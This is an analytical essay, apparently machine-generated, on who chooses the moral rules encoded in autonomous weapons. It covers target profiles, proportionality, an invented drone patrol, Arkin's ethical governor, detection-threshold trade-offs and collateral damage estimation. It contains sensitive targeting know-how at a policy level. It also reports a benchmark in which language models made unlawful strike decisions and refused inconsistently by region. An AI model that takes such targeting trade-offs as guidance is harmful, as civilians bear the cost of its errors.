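# Whose values autonomous weapons encode: moral rules, command responsibility and democratic oversight

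## How an order becomes a rule inside a weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than forty years. The best-known early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from incoming missiles. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* how the Phalanx searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit without an operator's input.

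People define what counts as an enemy for an autonomous weapon by giving it a target profile, a generalised description of a type of target in terms that sensors can measure, such as shape, heat, speed or radar signature. The weapon strikes when something matches the profile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and even a landmine fits this description.

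The Israeli Harpy, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target, is a more typical case. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on one that matches, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People decided beforehand that active enemy radars are lawful targets, filled the library, and set how close a match had to be, but nobody chose the particular radar that the Harpy destroys.

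A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or strikes for a human to approve or reject. One example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. US forces reportedly used it to identify priority targets and help choose munitions during the US-led air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Maven applies no force, so the law does not treat it as a weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon falls under all the rules that govern weapons. In practice the two can become similar, because an officer who approves every proposal adds little to the software's decisions. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency of users to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong.

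The distinction between autonomous weapons and ordinary guided ones depends on what the human has selected. At the final 2026 session of the UN expert group on these weapons, the chair explained, according to an automatic UN transcript, that a particular formation the attackers have themselves identified is a target chosen by humans, but a class of targets within which the system determines what to strike is not. Under the definition the United States uses for its own forces, a weapon can be autonomous even if operators supervise it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers or officials, argue that autonomy comes in degrees, and that one should ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets rather than whether it is autonomous. That is sensible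 advice for an engineer or a commander, but a legislator who wants to ban autonomous weapons still has to define which weapons the ban covers.

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral judgement into machines. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the field has one consistent subject, because its weaker versions use "ethics" to mean little more than safe behaviour, and its stronger versions may describe machines that do not exist. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor proposed a scale for such machines. At the bottom are machines whose use merely has ethical effects. Next come machines with safety built into their design, such as a good autopilot, then machines that calculate explicitly with ethical quantities. At the top are agents who can make moral judgements and justify them, as an average adult can. A weapon that will not fire beyond a line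 on a map belongs with the autopilot. One that estimates civilian deaths and compares the estimate with a limit comes closer to explicit calculation, but it cannot judge whether the limit is a good one.

### The law of an attack

The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on attackers, whatever weapon they use. The principal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

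Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others become lawful targets only through their use and can lose that status within the hour. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service before the strike. A target profile that fits the bus while it carries soldiers still fits it after it returns to civilian service.

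Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule includes no figure for excessive harm and no rate of exchange between harm and advantage. Assessing proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack may be lawful even if it kills civilians, and unlawful even if its target is military.

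Precautions are the practical steps the law requires before and during an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the circumstances of battle, but Human Rights Watch argues, reasonably, that attackers can't use a shortage of time as an excuse if they created it by adopting a faster system.

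### An invented patrol

An invented patrol will serve as the example from here on. A commander sends an armed drone over a stretch of road for 30 minutes with orders to attack military trucks. The drone is programmed with a map boundary that it may not cross and a casualty threshold, which is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is forbidden. It has no radio link, perhaps because the enemy jams the frequencies, so nobody can recall it or give the higher approval. It must therefore hold its fire whenever the expected deaths exceed the threshold.

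Most autonomous weapons now in use operate in simpler conditions than the patrol. The ICRC reports that they attack missiles, radars or ships, usually where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. The same paper describes a trend towards more kinds of targets and more kinds of places. The patrol is at the far end of that trend because it uses a mobile weapon, without supervision, on a road that civilians may also use.

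### From treaty to strike

The states that negotiate treaties are at the top of the chain. They have agreed that the patrol must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, but not how long such a drone may fly, how much certainty is required, or how many deaths are too many. Some states have not joined even the main treaty, Additional Protocol I. Türkiye, which is one of them, told the UN group in 2026 that it reads the group's text as binding each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Sari notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Apart from those on landmines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants one that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. In November 2026 governments agreed to further talks without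 firmly committing to limits, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

A national legislature can go further than the treaties. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which is not law. It would require limits on the time, area and set of targets of each weapon, and a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Under one clause, an unmanned weapon that loses communications may not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not previously selected. If the patrol's drone lost contact, whether it could attack a truck would depend on whether choosing "military trucks" counts as selecting the target. The clause mentions general classes of targets among the things an operator might select beforehand, which favours the commander.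 But it also mentions individual targets, and nobody has selected this particular truck.

Ministries of defence then decide whether to develop and field such a weapon, and what tests and approvals it needs first. The American policy, Directive 3000.09, covers everything from design to use in the field, as the text annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) shows. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy prohibits neither developing nor using these weapons. A general policy like this does not settle where, when or against whom a weapon will be used.

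Governments and senior commands issue rules of engagement for a particular conflict, which are orders on when and how their forces may use force. These can be much stricter than the law. In the invented case, they might forbid attacks near a town or let only a general approve a strike expected to kill any civilians. In NATO's procedure for choosing targets, political guidance determines which sets of targets anyone may consider. Officers then find and study candidates, test the intelligence behind them, confirm that each is a lawful objective, and rank them by priority. Immediately before an ordinary strike, someone must also confirm that the object in view is the one on the list. The patrol has no such list because the officers have approved a category of target, so the drone makes the last confirmation.

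The commander turns all this into an order, which for the patrol specifies the road, the 30 minutes, the boundary and the kind of target. The UN group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists almost the same items as ways to control a weapon's effects: types of target, duration, area and the number of attacks allowed. The commander need not specify in the order how a military truck appears on camera.

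An engineer has to define the weapon's target profile. The engineer's settings rank near the bottom of the chain of authority, but they are often made early, since a company may have built the profile years before the commander heard of the road. In the Harpy, the profile is a library of radar signals. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode in which the software learns beforehand what types of target look like, so it uses visible features as stand-ins for the ones that matter in law. A truck's outline is one such stand-in, but it doesn't show whether the army has sold the truck to a farmer.

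The required confidence is also a setting. In an invented example, 10 military trucks and 300 civilian vehicles use the road during the half hour. At a loose setting, the software recognises 9 of the trucks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a truck, which gives 9 correct matches and an average of 3 wrong ones. At a strict setting, it recognises only 6 trucks but mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand, so the wrong matches fall to an average of 0.3. The strict setting therefore lets three more trucks escape and spares an average of 2.7 civilian vehicles. Somebody has to choose the setting, because neither the treaty nor the commander's order specifies it.

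The machine still has to gather sensor data, compare it with the profile, select one vehicle and fire. Lawyers disagree about whether the law permits this. The ICRC holds that human beings must make every legal determination about an attack, and must do so before activation if nobody can intervene afterwards. The commander must therefore be satisfied that any strike the drone could carry out, anywhere in the area and at any minute, would be lawful. Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the particular object. A commander can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object the sensor detects is a launcher or, in the Lieber Institute article's example, an ice-cream van. That can only be determined after activation. If every determination had to come before, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC itself does not go that far.

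Sari is surely right that nobody can identify a truck before it appears. The ICRC can accept this and still insist on conditions so narrow that anything matching the profile would be lawful to strike. Such conditions exist for missiles over open sea, but they are hard to imagine for trucks on a road with farm traffic.

Sari's alternative does not solve the patrol's problem either. It offers three ways to meet the duties that arise after launch. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which requires a radio link. It can weigh civilian harm against military advantage itself, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot do this. Or it can break off whenever it expects any harm to civilians or their property, in which case the casualty threshold has to be zero. Any higher threshold replaces the judgement the law requires, about this truck's military value and the people near it,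 with a fixed number.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose now that the drone burns a grain lorry and kills its driver. "Who is responsible?" can mean several things.

Causal responsibility covers everything that helped bring the death about, including the drone's match, the engineer's setting, the commander's order, the ministry's approval and perhaps a mechanic who left a lens dirty. Müller compares this to responsibility for a car, which is spread over its maker, its driver, its mechanic and the authority that maintains the road, and sees nothing peculiar to AI in such a spread.

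Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew, could have foreseen and was free to do. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets these conditions. Criminal responsibility is narrower. A court must find that a particular person committed a defined crime, ordinarily with intent or knowledge, so the engineer might deserve some blame for a careless setting without having committed a crime. State liability is separate from both. A state answers for the unlawful acts of its armed forces and may owe reparation to the driver's family, or to the state that represents them, even if no court convicts anyone.

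The GGE on LAWS draft provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This excludes the drone but doesn't specify which of the people listed is responsible. The Senate bill's requirement for a named commander is one attempt to ensure that at least one of them is legally responsible.

Anyone in a parliament, court or headquarters who has to judge the patrol will therefore need answers to three questions. Are the rules inside the drone only the decisions of the people who wrote them? Can it be right to give an order that accepts civilian deaths before anyone knows who will die? And can elected bodies oversee rules written partly in military orders and partly in software?

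## Finding who chose each moral rule

An encoded rule is any setting, constraint or learned pattern in a weapon that determines whom it may attack. Some of the invented patrol's encoded rules appear in the commander's order and some in a configuration file. Others appear in no document, because the software learned them from example pictures. Anyone who wants to know who chose these rules can start by listing them and writing a name beside each.

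| Encoded rule | What it settles for the patrol | Who probably chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Only military trucks may be attacked | The commander, within the rules of engagement |
| Training labels | Which pictures counted as military trucks when the software learned | Workers hired by the manufacturer, following its instructions |
| Confidence threshold | How sure a match must be before the drone fires | An engineer, perhaps after tests by the ministry |
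| Map boundary | Where the drone may fly and fire | The commander's staff |
| Casualty threshold | How many expected civilian deaths stop a strike | A senior command |
| Abort rule | What makes the drone break off an attack it has begun | An engineer, working from the ministry's requirements |

Moral rules set by training labels are the easiest to overlook. A labeller looks at a photograph of an unmarked green flatbed lorry and has to classify it as military or civilian. If the instructions are to count every green lorry as military, the drone may later attack farmers who bought army surplus lorries, and neither the commander nor the minister will have seen those instructions.

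Someone also has to decide which facts the software considers. In the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, discusses software that would predict whether a person is a serious enough security threat to detain. She suggests it might consider hostile acts, age, past detentions, past employment, communications and tribal relationships. Whoever includes tribal relationships has decided that some people will come under suspicion because of their relatives. Deeks wants lawyers, officers and programmers to make these choices together before the software's training begins.

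Deeks once expected autonomy to move legal decisions towards Washington. In the Lieber Institute's *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020), she notes that military lawyers in the field usually assess a particular target without anyone from the State or Justice Departments present. Once part of that assessment is written into software before deployment, those departments can ask for a say in it. She was less hopeful five years later in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book on secrecy and military AI. There she doubts that lawyers now get involved so early, partly because agencies buy many of their tools from private companies.

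The list also needs dates. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* discusses an enemy who put tyres on tanks so that sensors no longer recognised them as military objects, and argues that forces should update their targeting software in the field, sometimes within hours. The name beside "target class" might then be that of a technician who changed the software on the morning of the flight.

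### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a control system for armed robots in which most such rules would be explicit. The US Army paid for the work. In his 117-page report of 2007, Arkin described his steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reprints the report's conclusion.

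The best-known component is the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release a weapon. It checks each proposed attack and passes, modifies or blocks it, but does not look for targets itself.

Arkin's team wrote each rule as a record. One field marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation, and another gives its origin, such as the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The record also holds an English description, a switch that turns the rule on or off for the mission, and a logical formula that the computer can test. Rules from the laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can change without "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement go into a short-term store for each mission.

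The governor lets the drone fire only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The sensors have identified the target with more certainty than the threshold set for that mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

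The fourth condition makes the design stricter than one that permits whatever the law does not forbid, because the weapon fires only if it has been instructed to attack this kind of target.

If all four conditions hold, the governor searches for a less harmful way to attack. It starts with the most effective weapon on board, rejects any release point that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from each of the rest. It selects the release point with the lowest estimate and compares that estimate with the harm allowed by a table, which grades the target's military importance from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no harm to civilians or their property, level 2 allows low harm, levels 3 and 4 medium harm, and level 5 high harm. If the estimate is too high, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

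An operator can override the governor. According to the science writer Paul Hyman, the override would send a message to military lawyers for review after the action, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add a program that advises operators of their responsibility before the mission starts.

The team demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation. In one scenario, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were near a cultural landmark. In another scenario, the drone detected an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare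 both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

The decision that those people might die came from several sources. The simulated rules of engagement created the obligation to attack convoys, and a mission planner would have graded the convoy's importance. The researchers stated that they had invented the table of tolerable harm and the blast radii. They also chose the order of the search. The drone carried missiles with a much smaller blast, but the governor is set to try a less effective weapon only when the most effective one fails the test. That order may be sensible, since the invented figures give the bomb 90% effectiveness against a small convoy and the missile only 20%. But in setting it, a programmer judged how much risk to bystanders a better chance of success is worth.

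The cemetery rule contains a similar choice. Its origin field reads "Laws of war", and its description is that nobody may attack cultural property. The formula, however, forbids attacks on any identified target close to a cultural landmark. Someone extended the ban to the area around the property, and someone, perhaps the same person, decided how large that area is. The rule now protects more than the law requires, which many people will welcome, but Arkin's origin field doesn't show that the programmers extended it.

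The simulation showed that software can quickly apply such rules to facts it already has, but it did not test whether a drone can establish those facts. Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets accurately and report how certain each identification was, and called this a major assumption.

The Army study ended in 2009, according to Georgia Tech's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (2010). Arkin told Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after submitting such a project, though the Defense Department kept talking to him. Hyman thought no one knew whether the department would use the design. Arkin told Weng in an interview that his laboratory later adapted the governor for health care.

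### The choice inside a threshold

The governor's second condition depends on the required certainty. As in the earlier example of a loose and a strict setting, lowering that requirement destroys more trucks but also more civilian vehicles. In this version the error rates are the same, but 1,000 vehicles use the patrol's road, 20 of them military and 980 civilian, and the drone attacks everything its software flags. Setting A is loose and setting B is strict.

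| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles correctly flagged | 90% of 20 = 18 | 60% of 20 = 12 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 1% of 980 = 9.8 | 0.1% of 980 = 0.98 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 65% | 92% |

Setting A destroys six more military trucks than setting B but also hits about nine more civilian vehicles, or roughly three for every two extra trucks. An engineer might choose A just because 90% looks better than 60% in a test report. The engineer would then have accepted that exchange, even though no file, order or statute contains a rule about how many civilian vehicles a truck is worth.

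The ratio of civilian vehicles to trucks also depends on the road. If only 2 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, moving from B to A hits an average of 0.6 more trucks and about nine more civilian vehicles, or 15 for each truck. That ratio is ten times worse because the commander chose a road with fewer targets, even though the engineer changed nothing. Neither of them alone chose the ratio, since the engineer didn't pick the road and the commander probably didn't know the error rates.

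These wrong hits are mistakes of identity, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to them. Proportionality concerns incidental harm, such as the death of a passer-by when a bomb destroys a real military truck. The law sets no acceptable error rate for identification either. A commander who wants to take responsibility for the decision needs both error rates, measured on traffic like that on the actual road, and an estimate of how many military vehicles will be there.

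### The case that people chose everything

The philosopher Michael Robillard would attribute all of this to people. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he argues that a weapon either is or is not a moral agent, meaning something that can guide itself by moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. If it is an agent, it bears its own share of the blame, and people might wrong it by switching it off or making it fight. If it is not, the people who designed and used it are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. A harm that none of them could have foreseen is an accident, like any other unforeseeable malfunction in war.

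Robillard thinks a weapon is best understood as a social institution. On this view, it makes no moral difference whether a set of procedures is carried out by software or by workers in an office building. In the abstract of a longer paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard argues that opponents are incoherent when they say the weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Some philosophers use that claim to argue for a responsibility gap.

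*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made, though it does not conclude that this makes the weapons harmless. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that today's weapons cannot choose principles to live by and instead "inherit their goals from us."

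This is a convincing argument that present weapons have no values of their own, but it doesn't follow that the rules merely reflect what commanders and legislators decided. That would be true only if commanders and legislators had made the choices, and if every rule had been a choice. The simulated taxi doesn't meet the first condition, because programmers decided much of what happened to it.

Robillard's comparison counts against the other requirement. An office can refuse a widow her pension because two departments wrote forms that nobody compared. People caused the refusal, but nobody decided on it. Robillard concedes that a weapon's output may not match the intentions of those who contributed to it, and replies that this happens in any collective undertaking. That is a good reply to the claim that autonomy creates a new kind of moral puzzle, but it is less help to a legislator who wants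 to know which decision to reverse.

A commenter on the blog post said that one group may program a weapon to learn and another may program it to fire according to what it has learned, so any one person's act may be only weakly connected to a death. Even if nobody but these people could be blamed in principle, there might be no workable way to trace the blame to any of them.

### Rules that software learned

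The patrol's image software is a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Training changes the program's many adjustable numbers until its answers match the labels, without anyone writing down what a military truck looks like.

Suppose that most of the military trucks in the training pictures were on dirt tracks and most of the civilian lorries were on tarmac. The program could score well by responding to dust. It would then attack a farmer's lorry on a dry day, although no labeller, engineer or officer ever decided that dust makes a vehicle a target. The opposite error actually happened with the tanks that had tyres on them. The software treated them as if they were not tanks, although presumably nobody had decided that it should.

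Engineers can't simply open the program and read the rule. Deeks explains in *The Double Black Box* that even designers struggle to understand how such systems reach their results, and that a system's own explanation may be made up. She also thinks that making a system easier to explain tends to make it less effective, so a ministry may have to give up some performance to learn more about the rules it is using.

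Robillard could answer that somebody chose to field the software without finding out what it had learned. That is probably right for the purpose of assigning blame, but taking a risk on an unknown rule is different from choosing the rule. If a parliamentary committee asks to see how the drone recognises trucks, the ministry can give it at most the training pictures, the labels and the test results.

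Research on language models, the software behind chatbots, gives more evidence of rules that no one chose. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested a range of models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well their decisions complied with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19% and restricted weapons 11%. The better models mostly avoided gross errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when several tactical aims competed.

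A drone without a radio link can use only the software it carries, so the gap between large and small models matters. A ministry might approve a system based on a large model's results and then field a smaller one that fits on board. This substitution would look like an engineering decision, but it could change how often the weapon proposes unlawful attacks.

The most telling result is that models sometimes refused scenarios, but never those set in post-Soviet Eurasia, even though the violence there was as severe as elsewhere. *WARBENCH* attributes this to companies patching their models against particular problems instead of giving them a general grasp of military safety. If that is correct, people at the companies decided to add protection in some cases, and probably nobody intended to leave one region without it. Newer models may well score higher on the law on average, but a regional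 difference like this could remain.

These tests examined written decisions, and a model that only proposes strikes is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. The scores also depend on how the researchers interpret the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often a model chooses purely civilian targets, which it treats as a clear conflict with the duty of distinction. It separately counts attacks on dual-use infrastructure, such as power stations that serve both civilians and the military. The lawfulness of these attacks depends on proportionality and the precautions taken, so the researchers treat a high count as a sign of legal risk rather than a violation. They could automate the counting but still needed a person to judge the hard cases.

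### Turning law into code

Writing the rules by hand would avoid the dust problem. But legal language leaves so much open that a programmer has to add to it, even when the law looks simple.

The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment by Lisa Shay, who has been a professor at West Point, and several colleagues. They recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue speeding tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Each programmer had to decide whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and whether its duration mattered. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin, because the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the legal speed.

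Deeks adds in *The Double Black Box* that the researchers told one group of programmers to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and another a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. A detailed specification leaves fewer choices to the programmer, but the person who writes it makes them instead.

The patrol's abort rule, which turns the duty to call off a mistaken attack into code, raises the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose the drone estimates ten times a second how likely it is that the vehicle is a military truck. If one low reading is enough to abort, a passing shadow will make the drone call off an attack on a real truck. If it needs 20 low readings in a row, it will ignore up to two seconds of evidence that it is about to kill a farmer. The treaty doesn't specify how many readings to require, and probably no general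 has considered the question.

Deeks accepts that abstract legal terms are very hard to put directly into code. Tax software can do this reliably, but distinction and proportionality depend far more on context. In her Lieber Institute article, she proposes a more modest arrangement. Lawyers and programmers identify the relevant law and the facts that matter to it, then train software to predict those facts and give a confidence level. A military lawyer then decides whether the prediction satisfies the legal test and advises the commander.

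Deeks suggests displaying only recommendations that the software has high confidence in, so the confidence threshold determines what a lawyer sees. This is a good plan for decision-support systems, but it doesn't fit the patrol, because no lawyer reviews the predictions of a drone without a radio link. The threshold there determines who dies, so the people who set it have in effect made the legal decision for every vehicle on the road.

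Deeks also sees advantages in coding. Officials would have to agree beforehand on which law applies and which facts matter, and could more easily reconstruct and audit their decisions afterwards. An army that has always relied on the word "feasible" might discover that its own lawyers disagree about what it means. Coding would bring more of the drone's rules under the control of people with the authority to make them, provided that those people specify the rules themselves, but it would not mean that they had already decided these questions.

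### Whether morality can be codified

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser see a deeper obstacle than vague drafting. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) sets out their argument. They hold that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could codify that judgement as a complete list of principles. They argue that nobody can do this, so a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

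To support the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified, they cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes seem wrong. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that moral judgement always depends on the particular case and never on general principles. Even philosophers who believe in general principles often think that applying them requires judgement. A rule against harming the wounded, for example, is useful only to someone who can tell when a man lying beside a rifle is wounded.

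The blog post questions both premises. It suggests that morality may be possible to codify, and that a programmer need not write down the principles because a computer could use machine learning to infer them from a large set of sample cases. Claims that AI can never do something have a poor record, so the post is right to doubt that morality can never be codified.

But this reply does not support the view that encoded rules merely reflect their authors' decisions. If programmers write the rules, they must make choices that the law and the orders left open. If a machine infers the rules from cases, it may pick up principles that nobody stated or approved. Even if the machine judged well, a parliament could not claim the judgements as its own.

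The post also makes the practical objection that it seems perverse to prefer a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time to a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant much of this. They accept that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out actions, but they distinguish these from mistakes of moral judgement. They also hold that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, and compare deploying one to deploying a sociopath who happens to obey the law. They do not call for an absolute ban, because they think that although there is always a strong moral reason against letting a machine make life-and-death decisions, a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

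This matters more for weapons whose tasks need more judgement. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) argues that autonomous weapons can't be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea hardly needs to be one. But the patrol may meet a truck with a family in the back and a driver waving a white cloth, and no list written before take-off is likely to cover every situation like that.

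### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin always hoped that robots could behave better than human soldiers, not that they would be perfect. Schieman lists the reasons for this hope: a robot feels no anger, fear or frustration, it can have better sensors and process more information, it avoids some of the biases that distort human judgement, and its designers can make it more cautious about harming civilians. According to its publisher, Routledge, Arkin's book shows that the first steps towards building robots that obey international law and behave more ethically than soldiers are within reach in the future.

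Deeks says in *The Double Black Box* that the US government similarly argues against a new treaty on the grounds that machines may come to follow existing law better than people do and kill fewer civilians. She thinks it is reasonable to say we don't know yet, but she expects it will be very hard for anyone to become confident that a machine complies. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more optimistic. He notes that people once thought self-driving cars were too difficult, and he now considers them at least ten times safer than human drivers. He suggests that with enough data on lawful targeting, a model might equal or surpass a human targeter and keep improving.

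The analogy with self-driving cars holds for recognising objects but not for the training data. Recognising a truck through smoke is like recognising a cyclist in the rain, and there is little reason to expect people to remain better at it than machines. But while anyone can count collisions, training a machine on lawful attacks requires someone to label past attacks as lawful or unlawful, including the disputed ones. The machine would learn the labellers' view of the law, along with any accidental patterns in the records. If all the labels came from the army that carried out the attacks, a model could match them almost perfectly and still repeat that army's worst habits.

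A better machine is not necessarily more cautious. A drone has no life of its own to protect, so its owners can let doubtful targets go. With setting B it would do that, and might well kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers at a roadblock. The same drone, with the same sensors and freedom from anger, hits ten times as many civilian vehicles under setting A. The moral improvement that Arkin hoped for depends on somebody choosing setting B and accepting that more enemy trucks will get through.

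### When everyone has signed one line

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to treating ethics as an engineering problem. Her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that morality is more than a system of rules to be applied, and that people learn what they owe one another by living together as beings who can be hurt. Software that processes statistics has no part in that life, so in her view people who would hand it moral decisions are confusing a machine that functions without help with a person who judges freely.

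Schwarz also criticises designs that spread responsibility over many points in a system. She argues that accepting responsibility for a badly written algorithm is not equivalent to accepting responsibility for taking a human life. When responsibility becomes one more function for engineers to allocate, the person who dies is no longer considered. Her *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) connects this to ethics gradually losing standing as computational reasoning has spread through human affairs.

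Part of Schwarz's argument is open to doubt. People have written rules for war for centuries, and a soldier who obeys a flat ban on shooting prisoners does better than one who relies on his sense of relationship with them. Her account of moral agency also gives an engineer no guidance on where to set a threshold. But engineers and officers can write good rules without believing that ethics is only rules, and her warning about divided responsibility applies to them directly.

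She draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who described how people in large organisations can be blameless within their roles. Each follows the rules of the job and can say they neither knew nor controlled the outcome. MacIntyre held that they share responsibility for having made themselves into such limited agents. In the patrol, the labeller followed the instructions, the engineer met the required detection rate, the staff drew the boundary correctly, and the commander chose a lawful class of target. Even if the list of encoded rules named a person for each rule, there might be no one who had seen that on this road the drone would probably hit ten civilian vehicles.

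The list therefore needs one more line, for the combined effect of all the others. Before the drone takes off, a named person should see how many military and civilian vehicles it is likely to hit on that road, at that hour and with those settings, and should have the authority to refuse.

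## Setting how many civilian deaths an attack may accept

Even a drone that always identified its target correctly could kill people driving behind the target or sleeping in the house next to it. The principle of proportionality permits some of these deaths. Many philosophers defend this permission with the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm an attacker intends differently from harm the attacker only foresees. An officer who approves dozens of strikes a week can't reopen that debate for each one, so armed forces have turned proportionality into a procedure, which has sometimes included a numerical threshold for expected civilian deaths.

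### From a target to an estimate

In the American procedure, staff first confirm what the target is. They then estimate the harm to everything around it, a step called collateral damage estimation, and compare the expected deaths with the casualty threshold. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the commander must ask someone more senior for approval.

The current American instruction on making these estimates is secret, but a public version from 2009 sets out five levels of analysis. At level 1, analysts confirm the target's identity and check whether any civilians or protected buildings are within reach of the available weapons. Level 2 repeats the check for a general class of weapon, such as guided bombs, and level 3 for a particular warhead. At level 4, analysts consider the fuse, the angle of approach and the construction of nearby buildings, since a thick wall may shield the people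 behind it. They stop at any level where they find no civilians inside the danger area. They estimate how many people would die only at level 5, using tables of how densely people occupy different kinds of building by day and by night.

Suppose one of the trucks on the patrol's road parks against a building, and 300 square metres of the building's floor space lie within the blast. A table invented for this example gives two people per 100 square metres by day and five by night, and assumes that a third of them would die. The estimate is then two deaths by day and five by night, although nobody has looked inside. Analysts can improve on the table by watching who comes and goes. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian casualties are not inevitable. They are a choice* (2017) describes American forces using surveillance to estimate the population within a proposed blast radius. That takes time, and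 a drone that spends only half an hour over the road may have too little left after it finds the truck.

The estimate cannot be more accurate than the population figures behind it. Marc Garlasco, who helped select targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily in 2021 that his team had relied on very old census data. Human Rights Watch (2024) found what looked like operational data in the source code of an Israeli army website that divided Gaza into 620 blocks. The population figures in the data matched a census about ten years old, though the organisation could not confirm how the army used them.

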